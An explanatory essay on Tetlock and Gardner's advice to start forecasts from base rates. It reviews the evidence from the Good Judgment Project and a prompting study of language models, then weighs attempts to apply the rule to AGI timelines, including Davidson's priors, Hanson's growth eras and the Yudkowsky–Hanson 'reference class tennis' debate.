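# Tetlock's "start with the outside view" rule and the dispute over using it for AI

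## The rule in "Superforecasting" and the evidence for it

*Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, is about forecasting world events and the people who are unusually good at it. Its best-known advice is to find out how often similar things have happened before looking at the details of a case, take that frequency as a first estimate, and only then adjust it. People have since applied this rule to when AI will match human abilities and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Others object that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI to use for this. The dispute depends partly on how well the rule works for ordinary questions. There is a fair amount of evidence on that, though some of it is weaker than people generally think.

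### The terms and where they come from

An outside view is an estimate based on how often an event happened in similar cases, ignoring the details of the present case. An inside view is an estimate based on those details and the causes at work. The reference class, which Tetlock's team also calls a comparison class, is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and reference class forecasting means using the base rate as the forecast or as its starting point. Some people use "outside view" more loosely.

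*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) includes two real answers to the question of whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017. The second remark gives little information, but a forecaster can use it to estimate a rough frequency of launches and then a probability.

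The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and grew out of an embarrassing episode in the 1970s that Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. Kahneman had assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would still take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. Fox had known this when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match with Fox's figure a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He argues for the outside view on the general ground that a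 well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. He also describes the base rate as an anchor for later adjustments, so his account already contains the two steps of Tetlock's rule.

The textbook team had committed the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to take less time than such tasks usually take. Everyday examples are homework and Christmas shopping that finish later than planned. Tetlock and Gardner write that Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, corrected his employees' estimates by doubling them and moving up to the next unit of time, so that one hour became two days. The outside view is close to ideal for planning because there are many earlier tasks of the same kind, with known outcomes.

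### The procedure

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviewed the book and the research behind it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally. His summary of the book's procedure comes to this:

1. Split the question into parts that are easier to answer. Tetlock and Gardner call this "Fermi-izing", after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It guards against answering the wrong question. Asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's body would turn up polonium, a careless forecaster ends up judging whether Israel would have been willing to kill him.
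2. Find a base rate for the parts, for the whole question, or for both.
3. Adjust for the details of the case, cautiously.
4. Look for other people's estimates and arguments, including arguments about how to split the question, and make up opposing ones.
5. Merge the results into one number, going back over the earlier steps until more work stops paying off.

The book illustrates the middle steps with a family called the Renzettis. The forecaster has many details about them and must judge whether they own a pet. In the passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, Tetlock and Gardner first look up the share of American households with a pet, about 62%, and then use the details to adjust that figure up or down.

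By how much? The book leaves that to judgment, but probability theory has a formula for it. Suppose that the family's details (a garden, say, and two young children) are twice as common among households with pets as among households without. That figure is invented for illustration. It is called a likelihood ratio, and the forecaster multiplies the odds by it:

- starting odds: 0.62 / 0.38 ≈ 1.63
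- new odds: 1.63 × 2 ≈ 3.26
- new probability: 3.26 / (1 + 3.26) ≈ 0.77

So the estimate rises from 62% to about 77%. If the details were more typical of homes without pets, with a ratio of one half, it would fall to about 45%.

The order of the steps makes no difference in this arithmetic, but it matters for people because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from whatever number they start with. Shortform's *Outside-in Thinking*, a summary of the book's argument, describes a forecaster who starts from a hunch of 10%, learns that the base rate is 45%, and moves only to 15%. The final answer then mostly reflects a hunch with no evidence behind it. Someone who starts from the base rate will still adjust too little, but at least the starting number has evidence behind it. Where the details really are decisive, however, someone anchored on the base rate will move too slowly, and much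 of the argument about AI is over whether it is such a case.

Tetlock and Gardner end the book with a list of commandments. In the third, they answer the objection that some events are unlike anything before them by saying that "uniqueness is a matter of degree". Superforecasters, they write, look for comparison classes even for the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony or the standoff between Greece and its creditors. This shows that a forecaster can nearly always find some class, but not which class to use, and the choice can change the forecast a lot. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, give the example of Iraq before the 2003 invasion, when US intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons too, the share was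 about 13%, and among Middle Eastern countries about 17%. Good evidence about Iraq itself could have justified going far above any of these figures. But Chang and colleagues argue that the gap between these figures and the analysts' confidence should have given the analysts pause, and that no record shows any of them considering it.

### The training experiment

Most of the evidence for the rule comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. University-based teams estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year moved the most accurate 2% or so into separate teams as "superforecasters".

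The victory by itself is poor evidence for starting with the outside view. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits it to four things: training; teams and prediction markets that encouraged careful thinking; the gathering of top talent; and the formulas that combined everyone's forecasts. Only the training taught people about base rates.

The project did test its training in an experiment, randomly assigning volunteers to either a module lasting less than an hour or no training, and then comparing their Brier scores. A Brier score measures error. For each possible outcome, the scorer squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), then adds up the squares. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score in the version used here is 2. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Someone who always says 80%, and is right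 80% of the time, scores 0.32, which Kokotajlo puts at about the middle of the pack.

Chang and colleagues report these averages for people who forecast on their own:

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

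The difference was statistically significant in every year. For an hour's reading at the start of a nine-month season, that is a good return.

But the probability training covered more than comparison classes and base rates. It also taught forecasters to average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. The scenario training in year 1 taught them to question assumptions, identify causal drivers and imagine best and worst cases. Much of that is inside-view work, and the scenario training helped just as much. The project merged the two modules from year 2, so no year of the experiment isolates the effect of base rates.

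Chang and colleagues found that the effect of training in years 1 and 3 came partly from diligence, because trained forecasters revised their answers more often and people who revise more score better. In year 3, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question, against 1.90 for the untrained.

Dropouts are a smaller worry. The analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. In year 1, that left 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If each group began with about 200 people, as Karvetski and colleagues' description of the design suggests, the trained people who stayed may have been more motivated. But dropouts are unlikely to explain all of the gain, because it was largest of the four years in year 2, when the groups were nearly equal in size.

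### Which part of the training helped

In year 4 the project tried to find out. By then the training taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, with C for comparison classes. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick the principles they had used, and they ticked at least one for 69% of their explanations. Forecasts with the 580 explanations tagged "comparison classes" had an average error of 0.17, while those with the next-best tags averaged 0.26. In an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce, comparison classes was the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy.

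People who say that Tetlock's research supports the outside view usually have this finding in mind, but it has several weaknesses. Forecasters chose the tags themselves, rather than having them assigned at random, and also chose which questions to answer. The tags are also self-reported. Two other principles, post-mortem analysis and "other perspectives", were significantly associated with *worse* accuracy. Chang and colleagues explain the first by noting that people normally conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast. Kokotajlo wondered whether a similar explanation might account for the success of comparison classes, since questions with a good reference class may simply be easier.

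Chang and colleagues partly answer Kokotajlo's worry. They describe the scores as standardised, meaning that each is compared with the average for the same question, which should remove differences in difficulty. But scores standardised that way should centre on zero, and the averages they report for the tagged, untagged and untrained groups are all well above it, so it is hard to tell how far the adjustment addresses the worry.

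The result for "other perspectives" is a good reason not to read the tags as causes, because that reading would imply that step 4 of the book's procedure makes forecasts worse.

Karvetski and colleagues, who include Tetlock and Mellers, later called the tagging evidence "far from decisive". They therefore trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations from words such as "last", "average" and "year", and ran it on 69,263 explanations from the same tournament. People whose explanations scored higher for comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32, and here the standardisation by question is clear. In year 4, the only year with both measures, the program's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.33 and the forecasters' own ticks at only 0.15. The two measures agreed rather weakly (0.29), which suggests that the ticks were a poor record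 of what people had done.

This answers the complaint about self-reports and weakens the one about easy questions. It doesn't show whether comparison classes make people accurate or whether able, hard-working people happen to write about them. In a second tournament, with 485 paid online workers, the correlation was 0.18, and the length of an explanation alone correlated with accuracy at 0.12. In both tournaments, weighing opposing considerations, which Karvetski and colleagues also measured, predicted accuracy about as well as comparison classes did. Such weighing matches the later steps of the book's procedure better than the tags do.

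One experiment has tested the instruction alone, on AI models instead of people. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. One prompt told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case, which is almost exactly Tetlock's rule. It lowered the average error by 0.011, or about 5%, compared with a plain request for a probability. This gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but a simpler analysis found a significant gain of 0.016. The two prompts with the largest gains, out of the 37 compared with the plain request, both concerned base rates. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts clearly worse. In a follow-up, combining the base-rate instruction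 with step-by-step reasoning produced no gain in the main analysis. Language models are an imperfect stand-in for people, but the instruction seems to give them a small benefit that is hard to distinguish from noise.

Kokotajlo also cites Tetlock's first tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, as strong evidence for the outside view. In it, formal models and simple extrapolations of past trends beat all the human experts. That result is evidence against trusting experts' stories, but extrapolating a trend differs from counting how often something happened in past cases, so the success of one doesn't show that the other works. Kokotajlo also argues, however, that relying on base rates as often as possible is unlikely to beat a good mixture of methods. Half the Good Judgment Project's forecasters had training in reference classes, so presumably some of them used the outside view at every opportunity,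 yet the project's combined forecasts did at least as well as its best individuals.

Some admirers of the book go further than Tetlock and Gardner. The Econlib post calls the principle "outside first" but then argues that most people would forecast better if they gave up the news and used only base rates. It applies this to disasters in particular, arguing that they do happen but that almost all specific predictions of major ones fail. Tetlock and Gardner keep the second step, which is to adjust for the specifics of the case. Their third commandment is to balance the inside and outside views, and their last is not to treat the commandments as commandments.

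### How far ahead the rule reaches

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the near future. Most of the tournament's questions resolved between a month and a year after the forecasters first saw them. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed said that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and he writes in the book that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

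The first commandment is therefore to be selective about which questions to forecast. A simple rule of thumb is enough for "clocklike" questions, and even elaborate models do no better than guessing on "cloudlike" ones, so effort is useful on the questions in between. Tetlock and Gardner, writing in 2015, put the winner of the 2028 US presidential election among the questions not worth trying. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, an article for managers, also exclude questions that are entirely straightforward or seemingly impossible to predict. It is hard to know in advance which kind a question is. Tetlock and Gardner concede in the book that people usually discover how unpredictable something is only after trying, and that giving up on a predictable question is also an error.

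Tetlock has since found that the five-year limit varies by subject. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. They measured how well forecasters distinguished the cases that came true from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. All the scores for borders were at least 0.75. Change is slow and rare in both subjects, and the researchers suspect that the scores reflect fairly easy questions as well as good forecasters. The superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed drew a similar distinction within technology, saying that continued falls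 in the price of computing hardware are fairly easy to predict, while the appearance of new technologies is very hard to predict.

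## Three sets of past cases used as base rates for AI

Tetlock's rule is awkward to apply to AGI, which would be a new technology with no earlier cases to count and may be more than five years away. People who have looked for a base rate anyway have used very different sets of past cases. One set gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, another puts the chance of any AI-driven transformation near zero, and a third suggests that the world economy could one day double every week or two.

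### Past technologies and research goals

The most detailed attempt is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the usual starting date for AI research, and knows only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that AGI does not exist yet. He asks what probability that person should give, in 2021, to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

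Simply dividing successes by years gives zero, which would be the answer for anything that has never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a way round this. Treat each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, and start by considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of p gets a weight proportional to that. The average of p under those weights is the chance of success in the next trial:

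∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

After 64 years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66 and the chance of failure is 65/66. Each further failure lowers the chance of success slightly. The chance of 16 more failures, which takes us to the end of 2036, is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

and the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

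Davidson makes this calculation in order to reject it. The formula gives 1/2 when n is 0, so researchers using it in 1956 would have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson compares using the formula to guessing that a month-old building will probably last about another month. People already know that most buildings last longer than that, just as they know that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

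His solution is to replace the 1/2 with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. A second setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failures lower the estimate, as if the forecaster had seen some imaginary trials before the real ones began. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success. The chance of success after n failures is then 1/(N + n), and the chance of m more failures is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to

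1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%

In this version, 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson uses this against the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. If there was never good reason to expect quick success, the failure so far is weak evidence that AGI is far off, and a forecast well below 5% has to come mainly from having already believed that AGI was very hard.

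So nearly everything depends on the first-trial probability, which Davidson takes from four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
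| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Only the last row comes from a proper count, AI Impacts' measurement of how long notable conjectures stay open, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. For the first row, he lists 11 research efforts that all succeeded, with a median duration of 75 years. He tries to allow for having selected only successes, but he bases the figure of 1/300 on his judgment that such a field has about a 25% chance of success in its first 100 years, not on a tally of successes and failures. The second row is a check that the method, applied to every ambitious project at once, would not predict an absurd number of breakthroughs, rather than a set of past cases.

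Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036.

Years are also a crude measure of effort. In a second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that the answer would stay the same if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. He estimates that it has grown at about 11%, so each year contains more trials, and the central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Computing has become cheaper and budgets have grown, so the estimate rises to 15%. This version is partly trend extrapolation, because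 the number of trials before 2036 depends on a forecast of spending. Davidson used two scenarios for the most expensive training run by then, $100 million and $100 billion.

His final figure is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He calculated it by giving each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%, then shifting weight towards whichever of these had implied a lower chance of AGI existing by now.

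### What the calculation leaves out

Davidson deliberately excludes everything about what AI systems can do. This has an odd effect as time passes. If no AGI exists by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures with ten years left, and the calendar-year calculation falls to

1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

whatever AI has learned to do in the meantime. A field that had stood still since 2020 would get the same figure as one on the verge of success. The versions based on researchers and computing respond to how much effort people put in, but they also ignore what the effort produced.

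Davidson defends the figure as a prior, a starting probability that a forecaster then updates with other evidence. This matches the two steps of Tetlock's rule, and Davidson made one such update himself. In 2021 he thought the state of the technology might rule out AGI for five years, and assuming that it did lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

Others object to the trials themselves. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, explains the report in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) and calls the constant chance per trial "somewhat dubious". A commenter on the LessWrong version called the prior "useless", arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", that no sensible probability attaches to one, and that it would reveal nothing about later attempts.

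Davidson had anticipated part of this. He built versions of his model in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, so that success in the early years is almost impossible. With a first-trial probability equivalent to 1/300, the estimate for 2036 rose only from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred. This answers the complaint about a constant chance fairly well. But he kept the probability of success within the first 100 years the same in every version, and the commenter's deeper complaint is that nobody has good grounds for such a number. Davidson has only the four reference classes to support it.

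### How far current forecasts are from this prior

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give much higher probabilities. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and one of them is the same Daniel Kokotajlo who reviewed Tetlock's research. They forecast two events, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development much:

- A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027.
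- "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The second event is closer to Davidson's AGI, though his definition also includes a limit on cost. Their methods also differ from his, in that they mainly continue recent trends and model how AI speeds up AI research. Their biggest reason for changing their minds was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. They admit that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. This is a reason for caution about detailed models, including the revised one, although in this case the error was an underestimate.

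Some forecasters expect AGI later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself to the point of surpassing every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040. That is a different event, so the 2040 date shouldn't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected the views of many sceptics and other revised forecasts from the same weeks, including Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

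After 70 failures, Davidson's calendar-year version gives AGI a chance of 1/370 in 2027, or odds of 1 to 369. A forecaster has to multiply those odds by about 200 to reach 35%, and by nearly 700 to reach 65%. So if we treat Top-Expert-Dominating AI and Davidson's AGI as the same event, today's evidence for its arrival in 2027 would need a likelihood ratio of at least 200.

That is a lot, but evidence that something is nearly finished can be that strong. Davidson says that nobody needs a prior for when the next iPhone will be released once the date has been announced. The evidence about AI is much less clear than an announcement, and Erdil and the AI Futures Project interpret it differently. Their disagreement is about the second step of Tetlock's rule, and a better base rate would do little to settle it.

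### Failed prophecies

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a much older post on the forum LessWrong, uses a less favorable reference class. In it, a user called taw groups belief in the Singularity, the idea that AI more intelligent than humans will rapidly transform the world, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. taw calls this class "huge and with consistent 0% success rate". According to taw, beliefs in almost omnipotent beings have the same record, and predictions based on technology that is nowhere near existing do only slightly better. taw concludes that the Singularity is very unlikely, and that people who disagree should either find a convincing class with a better record or explain when the outside view fails.

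taw doesn't list any of these beliefs or say how many there were, so the 0% is an impression. One commenter asked for a proper data set of long-range forecasts about science and technology, and how they turned out. Even a genuine zero would not make the probability zero. After 1,000 failures Laplace's rule still gives 1/1002, and Davidson's lower starting points would make it smaller but not nothing.

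A more serious problem is deciding what belongs in the class. Commenters pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. taw answered that such changes were slow and gradual. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the class to sudden transformations after someone has produced a counterexample. Another commenter, michaelsullivan, noted that the same method would count against any new technology, because before the first success there are either no earlier attempts or only failures. In 1900, for example, it would have ruled out the aeroplane.

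taw's best reply is that unusual things do happen but people can rarely tell in advance which ones. The example is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which many people now call inevitable and which, taw says, nobody predicted. A commenter called MatthewB objected that everyone he had known in the intelligence services in the late 1980s expected it within ten years. He then asked around and reported back that only two people had made a firm prediction, one of them more or less after the event. That supports taw's view of human foresight. It is an argument for distrusting confident forecasts of a transformation, though, and a long way from showing that the chance of one is negligible.

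Davidson faced a similar worry about his method, which might seem to give decent odds that the Messiah will come or that someone will discover the philosopher's stone. He replies that those cases need different inputs. A serious scientific field is trying to build AGI, most relevant experts think it is possible in principle, and human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. None of this is true of the philosopher's stone. The reply is a good reason not to give AGI the success rate of religious prophecy, though it does not show that AGI is near.

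Another reply in the comments on taw's post is about predictions of human extinction. All of these have failed so far, but only survivors can check the record. They would find no past human extinction whether the risk had been one in a million or nine in ten, so they can't infer the risk from the record.

This reply is correct, but it covers only part of taw's class. Survivors would have noticed the arrival of a promised paradise or a disaster that killed half of humanity, so the record of those predictions still counts, as does the record of predictions that some technology would appear. The reply also removes only a reason to think extinction unlikely, and gives no reason to think it likely.

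It also doesn't fully excuse the people who made the failed predictions. If people predicted the end of the world only when they had excellent grounds, most of those predictions would come true and leave nobody to read them, so people still alive would find few in their history. The long list of failed dates shows that people make these predictions on poor grounds, which is a reason to look closely at the grounds for any new one, including predictions about AI.

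### Jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson looks at how fast things grew instead of at what people believed. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson describes history as a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. The speed-ups in the last column follow from dividing each doubling time by the next:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
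|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another jump of similar size came, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. Output grew a few hundredfold in each era before the next one began. Hanson took this as a weak sign that another jump might come within the next century.

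The projection rests on only three jumps. The first compares the size of animals' brains with the growth of early humanity, which are different kinds of thing, and every figure before modern times is a rough reconstruction. The last row is also shaky, because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's fitted curve is heading towards that pace, but elsewhere he has used about 15 years for actual growth. If the starting point is 15 years, the last jump shrinks to about 60 times, and the range for the projected doubling time widens to between three weeks and three months.

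The result is also hard to believe if taken literally. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67 million times larger in a year, and it would soon reach some physical limit. Hanson's figures are much more useful for estimating the size of the next jump than its date or cause. They don't show that AI will cause it, or whether people would benefit from it.

Others have read the same history differently. Davidson cites several economic models that extrapolate world output over the very long run and predict faster growth this century, but also notes that American output per person has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years. Larks, a commenter on taw's post, used 20-year periods since 1800 as the reference class. Fears about coal and food came and went in those periods while the economy kept growing at 2–3% a year, so Larks doubted that even advanced AI would change the trend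 much. Hanson's series and Larks's periods overlap and differ mainly in how far back they go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

Hanson and taw conflict less than they seem to, however, because they count different things. taw counts beliefs that a new world was coming, and Hanson counts the times one came. As far as anyone knows, nobody predicted farming. People may be hopeless at predicting transformations that happen anyway, in which case taw's record is a good guide to how far to trust such predictions but a poor guide to how often the world changes.

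## Yudkowsky's and Kokotajlo's objections, and the replies

taw and Hanson reach opposite conclusions, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they make the same mistake. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, argues that experiments have shown base rates to work well for one kind of question, and that the future of AI is a different kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recommended the outside view in 2019, later made a related complaint. People were using the term for so many methods that it no longer told a listener what the evidence was.

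### Many draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky starts from research on the planning fallacy. In one experiment, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so thinking about the details made the forecasts worse. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. They also said they had finished similar work one day before the deadline, so they could have forecast almost perfectly by repeating that figure and ignoring everything about the new essay.

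Yudkowsky accepts all this. His argument about AI then goes as follows:

1. A base rate beats a detailed plan when there are many past cases, when they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, and when roughly the same causes produced them all.
2. Homework and shopping meet these conditions. Each new essay is like another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls.
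3. Self-improving AI, meaning AI that redesigns itself to be more capable and then does so again, does not meet them. Hanson's earlier cases, such as the arrival of farming, are few and too different from it.
4. So experiments on homework and shopping give no reason to ignore arguments about how such an AI would work.

Yudkowsky finds Hanson's projection from past jumps in growth interesting but unpersuasive. He objects mainly to what Hanson added in 2008, that people prefer inside views partly because they show off knowledge, and that we should expect to hear excuses for why the next jump will be an exception. Yudkowsky takes this as advice to accept the estimate and resist adjusting it. His objection applies to the Econlib post's advice to use only base rates, but largely not to Tetlock's rule, which has adjustment as its second step.

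Yudkowsky's claim about homework has aged worse than the rest of his argument. In 2010, a commenter called it "something of a caricature" to discuss only planning problems, when simple models had beaten political experts in Tetlock's first tournament. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't read Tetlock's book, that such experts have dreadful incentives, and that he would distrust any model built after the event. IARPA's tournament began in 2011, with questions far more varied than homework. The link it showed between using comparison classes and accuracy is only a correlation, but it suggests that base rates may be useful for questions that resemble past cases somewhat less closely than Yudkowsky allowed, though AI that redesigns itself resembles them even less.

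Another commenter replied that if there is too little data for a reference class, there is probably too little for any other kind of reasoning, and that clever people's predictions about the future have a terrible record even when their reasons seemed good. This reply is harder to answer, because Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason for ignoring causal arguments about AI without giving anyone a reason to trust them.

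### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's complaint about reference class tennis applies to the first step of Tetlock's rule, taking the outside view. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, while taw compares it with failed prophecies. If Yudkowsky had to choose a reference class, he would pick huge changes in how things come to be designed. The two earlier members of that class are the origin of life and the appearance of human design alongside evolution. The class suggests that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious.

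He argues that nothing can settle whether this or any other reference class is the right one until the outcome is known and the forecast is no longer needed. If one AI suddenly improves itself far beyond everything else, people will say that it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say that it was like the start of farming. If nothing happens, they will say that it was like the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

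Yudkowsky (2008) had already made this point in *The Outside View's Domain*, by rewriting a dialogue of Plato's. The original argument is that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so the living must come from the dead, and souls must exist in the underworld. Yudkowsky's Plato defends this as an outside view. Whenever his opponent mentions a difference between death and sleep, Plato compares him to a software manager who insists that his project is special. The opponent then asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't light again the next day. Plato can only answer that the resemblance to sleep is self-evident.

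Hanson and Yudkowsky had such a dispute in the comments on the 2010 post, about whether aliens would be peaceful. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past examples of contact. Yudkowsky replied that one could equally well cite the stars, which no aliens seem to have consumed, or a trend of past contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances. Hanson accepted the stars as weak evidence. Yudkowsky suspected that in such cases people decide what they believe and then search for a reference class that supports it.

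Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and settle for "weak, vague predictions". He predicts, for example, that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, and that this will happen in one place instead of across the whole economy. Two people who disagree about a causal process can at least identify the step they disagree about, and sometimes test it. The 2008 dialogue gives the first Moon landing as a success for this approach, since engineers used what they knew about a new machine's parts to predict that it would work, though they understood those parts very precisely. Where people understand less, Yudkowsky thinks causal reasoning supports even a tentative conclusion only if the evidence is extremely lopsided.

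Yudkowsky ends with a good objection from Plato. Two people who argue about causes may merely end up agreeing on something foolish, and either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view. Yudkowsky doesn't answer this, and an argument's orderliness is not evidence that it will produce accurate forecasts. Yudkowsky's vague predictions also leave out what many people most want to know, such as the chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's estimate of 8% may be poor, but "eventually" doesn't give a probability for that date.

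### Hanson's and Tetlock's replies

Hanson replied in the comments that he was not trying to end the conversation, and that warning people that a type of argument tends to be weak is different from doing so. He had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had kept discussing them long after the post that Yudkowsky quoted. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end conversations, but maintained that this post did and that taw had done so more blatantly. The charge seems overstated in both cases, since Hanson's post asked for "a wary open mind" and taw invited critics to propose a better reference class.

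Hanson's more important reply was that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Every forecast relies on abstractions that leave out most details. Outside views tend to use surface features already known to be informative, while inside views use more internal features and longer chains of inference. The important question is how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky relies on "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson asked him to explain what those terms leave out, why those omissions are safe, and how well other people have done when using the terms to make predictions.

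Yudkowsky did not object to that framing. He proposed his own test, which is to list the past events without their labels and see how much one can infer from them about the future. He thought one could then infer very little about self-improving AI from farming. Hanson's questions are more useful, because people can investigate a track record, whereas they will just disagree about how much to infer from a bare list of events. But the questions are awkward for Hanson too, because his own abstraction, the growth mode, rests on only three jumps.

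The two men's forecasts also differed less than their methods did. As one commenter noted, an economy that doubles every week or two would itself be an explosion. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether one AI or the whole economy would speed up.

Tetlock also calls the division between the outside and inside views "blurry on close inspection" in a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (*Interview with Prof Tetlock on epistemic modesty, predicting catastrophic risks, AI, and more*). Someone who starts from the base rate of divorce and raises their estimate after hearing about a couple's quarrels is using both.

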